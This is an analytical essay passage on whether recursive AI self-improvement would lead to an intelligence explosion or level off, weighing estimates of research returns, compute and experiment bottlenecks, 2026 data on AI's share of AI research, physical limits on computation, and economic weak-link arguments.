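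In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answers that his argument defines each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, which rules out shrinking steps. This shows that the argument is consistent but not that such generations can be built. Chalmers agrees that this depends largely on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis has much the same role as the condition on r, and Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument for it.

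He also recounts a parody that a teacher suggested to him. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not usually produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so it cannot establish an explosion without evidence that the feedback is strong enough.

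Chalmers's evidence in 2010 was thin. He compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, and argued that a small difference in design ability had greatly affected what each could design. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

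Chalmers's other, stronger reply is that even if AI came close to the best possible algorithms, it could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the project did, which would need a vast amount of computing power. But the example shows that total research effort can keep growing even after individual minds reach a limit on how clever they can be.

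### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares research effort with progress. Its broadest series covers US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Erdil and colleagues report that this productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.27, while Bloom's team arrived at 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the last.

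Estimates for software are much higher. The next table gives the central estimates Forethought collected, mostly from Epoch AI, and what each implies about the difficulty of further progress.

| Field | r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.32 | 8.7 times |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
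| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.2 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.2 times |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes 1. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

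Forethought then raises its estimate of r for AI because some improvements, such as better prompting and tools, multiply the gains from better training, and because new abilities are worth more than efficiency figures show. It thinks each of these effects could as much as double r, and its best guess is 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements, and without them several of the estimates are close to 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues. It allows about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β, so r could fall on either side of 1.

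The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, which r alone doesn't determine and which is rarely clear from past data. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2, as in the example with a ceiling, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times. The first ten doublings together then take 7.5 times as long as the first alone. In Bloom's productivity data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues think the 66 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart.

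They also found only weak evidence in those data that the measured research effort affected productivity at all. If researchers counted the wrong people or left out another cause of progress, the ratio of the two growth rates doesn't measure returns to research. The same problem affects the software estimates, most of which measure effort by the number of researchers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describes the evidence for an r above 1 as suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues that experiments would do more to settle the question than further arguments from weak data.

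### Whether diminishing returns are enough to stop the loop

Thorstad makes the most careful sceptical case. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that its growth would then accelerate through many orders of magnitude. He cites Modis's 2012 chapter and the failed 1960 population formula as warnings against assuming that rapid growth will continue. This is the ordinary S-curve objection, but his other arguments apply directly to AI that improves itself.

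One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, whoever is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. His main example from computing is Bloom's finding that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up with Moore's law only by increasing their research effort by about the same factor.

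But these figures imply a high r. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings in transistors per doubling of research effort, or an r of about 5. Returns to chip research did diminish, since each doubling in transistors took about 14% more research than the last, but a feedback loop would stop accelerating only if each doubling took at least 100% more. Forethought cites estimates of r between 5 and 7 for computing hardware.

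Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. This makes the high r for chips less impressive. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If a thousand times as much computing power makes an AI system only slightly better at research, R is not proportional to A and the loop is much weaker.

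Whether the chess program Stockfish improved exponentially depends on the unit of measurement. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating into computing power, counting each gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. Stockfish's rating rose roughly in a straight line, so its efficiency by this measure grew exponentially.

For AI research, doublings of efficiency are the better unit to start from, because the self-improvement loop can continue without each copy becoming more intelligent. If an AI system can do useful research and its software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies. Thorstad's argument has more force if the remaining problems are too hard for any number of copies at the current level. A thousand average chess players working together would not necessarily beat a world champion, and some research problems may be similar.

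### Experiments, computing power and calendar time

Research also takes more than thinking. In *Thinkism*, Kelly uses the title word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without new evidence. He imagines a machine smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. Even a very clever reader couldn't learn how cells age from existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist. Experiments on living things take months or years, and physicists with a thousand times their present intelligence would still need a particle collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, but not to make it instant.

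This is a strong argument about medicine, and a good reason to doubt forecasts that a superintelligent machine would cure ageing within days. It is weaker against a self-improvement loop confined to software, because software experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to divide. They do need computing power, and the number of chips in the model is fixed.

Forethought treats this as a serious objection. The software in its estimates improved while computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more computing power for experiments. The effect on r can be large, for example if progress depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5, and β is 0.7.

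| What grows | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and computing together | (0.5 + 0.5)/0.7 | 1.4 |
| Researchers only, with fixed chips | 0.5/0.7 | 0.7 |
| AI researchers, while experiments become cheaper as fast as software improves | (0.5 + 0.5)/0.7 | 1.4 |

Historical data from the first case would suggest an explosion, but with fixed chips the feedback loop would die out. It would accelerate again if better software reduced the computing power needed for experiments at the same rate. Forethought thinks this is possible, since an algorithm that trains the same model with half the computing power also halves the computing power needed to test ideas on that model. It also notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments better and stop unpromising ones sooner.

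The main weakness of this reply is that some discoveries may matter only at the largest scale. Researchers may have found many easy improvements each time they got more computing power, and a fixed number of chips would stop them from finding more this way. To account for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Because 1 is in the middle of the new range, the estimate doesn't support a confident forecast of either an explosion or a fizzle.

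Training the largest models also takes months, and if each generation has to finish training before it can design the next, thinking faster would not help much. If training always took two months and each generation were twice as efficient as the last, software would improve 64-fold a year, which is exponential growth without acceleration towards infinity. Forethought replies that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, they could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion instead of preventing one.

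Thorstad uses arithmetic to show how bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and one-tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This rules out unlimited acceleration as long as the slow tenth stays slow. But a tenfold speedup would still allow software that doubles in efficiency every six months to double every 18 days.

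### Modis, Vinge and Kurzweil on machines

Modis discusses intelligent machines in a few pages of his 2012 chapter, but does not consider AI that improves AI. He argues that humans have a "physical intelligence" that lets their bodies grow, heal and fight disease, and that science hardly understands it. In his view, people who understood it would not give machines the power to overtake them. Machines trying to acquire this knowledge themselves would need bodies that could move around and do research, and he thinks they could not build such bodies without already having it.

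The last step would also rule out things that are possible. Humans learned anatomy without first understanding how their own bodies worked, and a robot that cannot heal itself can still carry out an experiment. A self-improvement loop in software would not need a body. Modis is right that people could choose to limit what machines may do, but that is a prediction about policy and has nothing to do with growth curves.

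He also argues that intelligence alone achieves little, since the most intelligent people are not generally the richest, happiest or most powerful. That may be true of individuals, but it applies less to a company that can run a million copies of a good researcher, because the feedback model depends on the total amount of research.

*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), printed Modis's chapter with short replies from Vinge and Kurzweil. Vinge barely mentions the curves. He defines the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so he considers the critical question to be how much computation and software that requires, and whether progress will reach that level. He sees good progress along several lines of research. His question is the right one to ask about an S-curve, but he does not estimate the level required, and he calls his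 view of the largest scales a matter of intuition and hope.

Kurzweil's reply deals mostly with which trends are relevant, as in his objections to transistor counts and GDP. He also objects that Modis describes him as measuring machine intelligence by speed of calculation. Kurzweil considers speed and memory necessary but not sufficient, and expects much of the rest to come from studying how the brain works. He does not estimate how much AI would speed up its own improvement either.

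In the same volume, Eden and colleagues include a more relevant argument by Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, which gives a reason for slow progress without assuming a fixed ceiling. They suggest that progress on one part of intelligence often reveals further parts that nobody had been studying, such as the role of the body or of consciousness. In their model, performance on each known part improves towards perfection, but new parts keep being added. With some settings, the total shortfall from perfect performance grows for a century.

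The model fits some of the history of AI, in which success at chess did not bring general intelligence. It fits recent years less well, because AI systems trained on language acquired many abilities at once and growth in METR's time horizons has sped up. Plebe and Perconti also chose the rate at which new parts appear instead of measuring it, and their result depends on that rate.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

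AI companies now have some direct evidence of how much AI contributes to its own development. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

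A share of 26% does not by itself speed up progress very much. If that work took no human time and the staff moved to the other 74%, the company could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much research. That is close to the low end of METR's estimate of a 1.3- to 3-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Higher speed-ups are possible because AI also helps with work that people lead.

The feedback model gives a rough idea of when partial automation would become explosive. If AI's contribution makes R proportional to A^s, where s is its share of the research, growth accelerates when s × r is above 1, so the share matters as much as r. With a share of 26%, r would have to exceed 3.8, which is close to the top of Forethought's range before it allowed for fixed hardware, while with a share of 80%, an r above 1.25 would be enough. These thresholds are approximate, because the 26% figure measures how much of the work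 AI leads, which is not quite the same as s.

The share has a known ceiling of 100%, so Fisher and Pry's method for market shares applies. A logistic curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Two measurements are very little evidence, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that growth below 2% or 3% of a market is a poor guide to later growth. AI may also be unable to do some research tasks, which would put the real ceiling below 100%.

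Figures on code output suggest that bottlenecks may limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If METR's estimate is right, progress became only about twice as fast. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks would lead one to expect such a gap. Much of the extra code may be of little value, and engineers still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

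Google DeepMind saw even less effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

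A steady rate doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If improvements are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep the rate constant, and AI may have supplied part of that growth. But the report is evidence against the view that the self-improvement loop was already accelerating at Google by October.

The head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon gave a different account. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed within a few weeks, since the company released several models that autumn. But the two statements do not necessarily conflict, because AI can help to build every new model without progress accelerating.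 The October report is the better evidence because it compared progress with an earlier trend.

Ege Erdil, who led the work on estimating returns to research, expects slower change. In a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027. These forecasts concern somewhat different events, but they are still far apart given that they rest on the same evidence. A period when computing power stopped growing while AI's share of the research kept rising would help show who is right. Software progress would then slow down if r is well below 1 and speed up if r is well above 1. AI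 companies are still buying more chips every quarter, so nobody has yet observed the loop under those conditions.

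## Whether an intelligence explosion that levels off would still transform the world

If a self-improvement loop starts and later hits a ceiling, how much the world changes by then depends on how far the ceiling is above the starting level and how quickly AI approaches it. Estimates of that distance range from a tenfold gain in economic output to a trillionfold gain in the efficiency of AI software, but these measure different things, so both could be right.

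### How many doublings are left

A quantity that has reached a share f of its ceiling can double at most log₂(1/f) more times. The table applies this to the time horizon of the best public AI models, which METR estimated at up to 27 hours in November 2026. The last column assumes that the horizon follows a logistic curve and currently doubles every 3.6 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth left | Doublings left | Ceiling of the time horizon | Time to reach 90% of the ceiling |
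|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 | 54 hours | 6 months |
| 13% | 7.7-fold | 2.9 | 208 hours (5 working weeks) | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 2,700 hours (1.4 working years) | 2.9 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 | 27,000 hours (13.5 working years) | 3.9 years |

The ceiling in the last row is 130 times as high as the one in the second row, but AI would take only about two and a half times as long to get close to it.

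The 13% row is the lowest ceiling that Modis's "knee" argument allows. His highest factor for remaining growth, 14, would put the ceiling at 378 hours, or nine and a half working weeks. Modis writes that growth of this size, in any trend that might contribute to a singularity, "would fall short of becoming alarming".

That is hard to accept for this trend. At a ceiling of 208 hours, an AI system would complete half of the software projects that take a skilled person five weeks. The ceiling would limit the length of the projects, but not how many copies of the system a company could run or how fast and cheaply they worked. If five-week projects cover most of what AI researchers do, AI could take over most of the research even at the lowest ceiling in Modis's range.

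The illustration assumes that the time horizon itself follows a logistic curve and that a bend would be visible by 13% of the ceiling. If the uncertainty in METR's estimates hid the bend for longer, the ceiling would be lower. The five-week horizon is also for a 50% success rate, which is too low for many uses. At 80% success, it would be about 30 hours, by METR's ratio for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Physical limits on computation

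Physics sets limits on computing that can be calculated without fitting a curve. The best known comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, for a limit of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

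The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations it performs. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

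The table compares these figures with current chips. The chip figures come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), and the limit for current chip technology comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

| | Operations per joule | Compared with the 2026 peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in real use | 10¹² | 1/25 |
| Nvidia's Rubin chip, advertised peak (2026) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 1 |
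| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ (5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵) | 2 |
| Limit of current chip technology | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 190 |
| Landauer's limit, as Forethought converts it | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 million |

The rows count operations of different precision, so the comparison is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Chips in real use are about a fiftieth as efficient as the brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate, and the brain is 600,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Chips of the current kind could double their peak efficiency seven or eight more times, and a new kind could in principle double it another twelve or thirteen times.

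Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Computers can in principle avoid this limit by using reversible operations, which preserve information, and engineers have built simple circuits of this type.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram laptop that converts its entire mass into energy, and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The laptop's memory would be a plasma at a billion degrees. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰. Computers at the time performed about 10¹⁰, 40 orders of magnitude fewer than the laptop. Lloyd calculated that closing this gap would take 250 years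 at the pace of Moore's law, and thought the law highly unlikely to hold that long.

These numbers are upper bounds, and a practical ceiling can lie anywhere below them. For example, the speed of light is a physical limit on how fast aircraft can fly. The Blackbird's speed record is about 1/300,000 of that limit, which leaves room for 18 more doublings, but the record has stood since 1976. Lloyd writes that there is no guarantee anyone will reach his limits.

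A limit on operations per joule also doesn't cap the total amount of computing, since companies can use more energy. Sharma estimates that data centres consumed about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and concludes that the amount of machine thinking depends far more on how people allocate energy than on physical capacity. Better software can also get more out of each operation. So we can't tell from Landauer's limit or Lloyd's whether AI will soon level off or keep growing.

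The brain is better evidence because it already exists. It shows that 20 watts is enough for human thought, so anyone who thinks machines cannot reach human intelligence has to explain what in the brain they cannot reproduce. But it does not show how to write the software, and Carlsmith says that may be very hard.

### How far software alone could go

Forethought estimates that better software could raise "effective compute" by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Effective compute counts an improvement in software as if it were extra computing power, so a program that learns the same things from half as many operations doubles it. The estimate has three steps:

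1. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime.
2. Extending past trends, Forethought assumes that a future model (it uses the name GPT-6) would need 10²⁹ operations to train. If each were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves five orders of magnitude to gain.
3. The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.

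The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, or 30 to 50 doublings, with a central estimate of 12 orders of magnitude. All of the spread comes from the third step, which is mostly judgement. The second step could also be wrong. If a model that matches top experts needed only 10²⁷ training operations, the central estimate would fall to 10 orders of magnitude.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that each jump between AI generations, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A trillionfold gain in efficiency, or 12 orders of magnitude, would then bring four such jumps, provided that the relationship holds far beyond the range observed so far. Better chip designs could add about 6 orders of magnitude, and more chip factories another 5, using only energy captured on Earth.

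The pace of improvement matters as well as the total. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold gain would take 25 years, and governments and companies could adapt during that time, but at ten times that rate it would take only two and a half years.

Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude are the distance to an effective physical limit, but an explosion could stall much earlier. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and AI progress then speeds up again only gradually, as AI takes over chip design and production.

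That could happen because acceleration stops when the returns parameter r drops below 1. Suppose r falls by an equal amount with each order of magnitude and reaches zero at the ceiling of 12.

| r at the start | Orders of magnitude before acceleration stops |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none |
| 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3.6 | 8.7 |

Davidson and colleagues give low, central and high estimates of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 for software. Under the central estimate, acceleration ends after a hundredfold gain, even though the ceiling is a trillionfold away. A distant ceiling is therefore not enough for a large explosion. But a hundredfold gain is still substantial if it starts from AI that already does the work of top researchers, because the same chips could then run a hundred times as many of these AI researchers.

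### The tasks that improve least

Economists have a reason to expect a much lower ceiling on AI's economic effect. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, whose equation for research appears in the previous section. Jones points out that the computing power on a desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people using it are not 100 million times as productive. Over the fifty years in which computing power doubled 27 times, output per person grew about 2% a year, which amounts to less than one and a half doublings.

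*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies an idea from the economist William Baumol to AI. When an industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened in farming. Spending shifts to whatever remains slow and expensive to produce. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

William Nordhaus tested a similar idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Computing can drive explosive growth only if it can readily replace other inputs. If it can, its share of the economy should rise as it gets cheaper. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near, but they used data from before AI could do much office work, so the results apply better to the older technology than to the current one.

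Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks in research also applies to the production of goods. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, one hour on each of ten tasks, and AI does nine of the tasks instantly and at no cost. If all the workers move to the tenth task, they can make at most ten times as many products. If they don't move, output doesn't rise at all, because the tenth task was already limiting it.

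If AI takes over a share s of working time and the rest stays unchanged, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work automated | Gain if AI works ten times as fast | Gain if AI works infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

Automating the first half of all work only doubles output, while raising the automated share from 90% to 99% can multiply it by ten. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore expects the large gains to come late, after AI has taken over the vast majority of what he calls weak links.

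Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested the idea on American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that machines improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did, so the main benefit of automation came from moving work from people to faster-improving machines. Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

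The paper's forecasts vary greatly with its assumptions. In one, which Coey (2026) cites in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* as typical of economists, output is 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, every kind of automation improves at the pace of Moore's law, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come sooner than the paper allows. An economy growing 13% a year doubles in less than six years, and one growing 30% a year doubles in under three.

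The effect of a tenfold gain would also depend on how quickly it came. American output per person grew about sixfold in the twentieth century, as the country went from horses to the internet. A tenfold gain over a century would be only slightly faster than that. Over twenty years, it would mean growth of 12% a year, with machines taking over nine-tenths of existing work within half a working life. Bottlenecks that limit AI to a tenfold gain could therefore prevent an economic explosion but still allow an irreversible change in how people live.

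The limit holds only while the remaining tasks stay the same. AI could help people do the last tenth of tasks faster, or robots could take them over. Buyers could also switch to products that need less of the slow work. The weak-link argument is strongest where a task has no substitute, such as a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years.

Some changes would hardly depend on total output. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one link. His example is someone using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

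Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) adds that GDP is a poor guide to when particular technologies will arrive. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. As an example, it cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build, which Binder found could double in size within weeks. Few people have done such studies, so nobody knows which technologies have bottlenecks that more intelligence could not remove.

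### The time of fastest change

A logistic curve begins to level off when growth is fastest, with half of the total still to come. A quantity that rises a thousandfold to its ceiling gains as much in its last doubling as in all the earlier ones combined, so people who live through the slowdown may see more change than those who lived through the acceleration.

Modis puts the inflection point in our own time. He wrote in 2012 that the baby boomers would witness more change than any generation before or after them. In his 2026 preprint, he still places the peak of change within their lifetimes and writes that these will probably be the most interesting times in human evolution.

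His latest fit also gives an amount for the change still ahead. He forecasts that AI will add more complexity to society than the internet did. The next group of milestones, around 2050, should add less than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor did together. Putting his fitted constants back into the formula gives these shares of all the complexity that human history will ever add:

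| Milestones | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Domestication of fire to the transistor | 27% |
| Internet | 19% |
| AI | 20% |
| The group expected around 2050 | 16% |
| Everything later | 19% |

The shares are no more reliable than the fit they come from, whose peak has moved each time Modis extended the data. But by his figures, AI and the milestones of 2050 together account for more change than everything from the domestication of fire to the transistor combined. That change would come after the peak, between 2023 and about 2085, within a single lifetime.
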